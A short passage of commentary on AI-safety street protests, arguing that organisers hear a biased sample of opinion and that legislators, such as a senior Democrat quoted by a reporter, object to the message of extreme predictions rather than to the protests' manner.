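The organisers are probably right that most people don't find a peaceful AI march ridiculous, given how many already think AI is moving too fast. But the people they talk to on the street are a biased sample, because those who think the protesters are cranks tend to walk past. Legislators are a different audience. The senior Democrat who told Solender that extreme predictions undermine credibility objected to the message, so more orderly protests would do little to win that member over.
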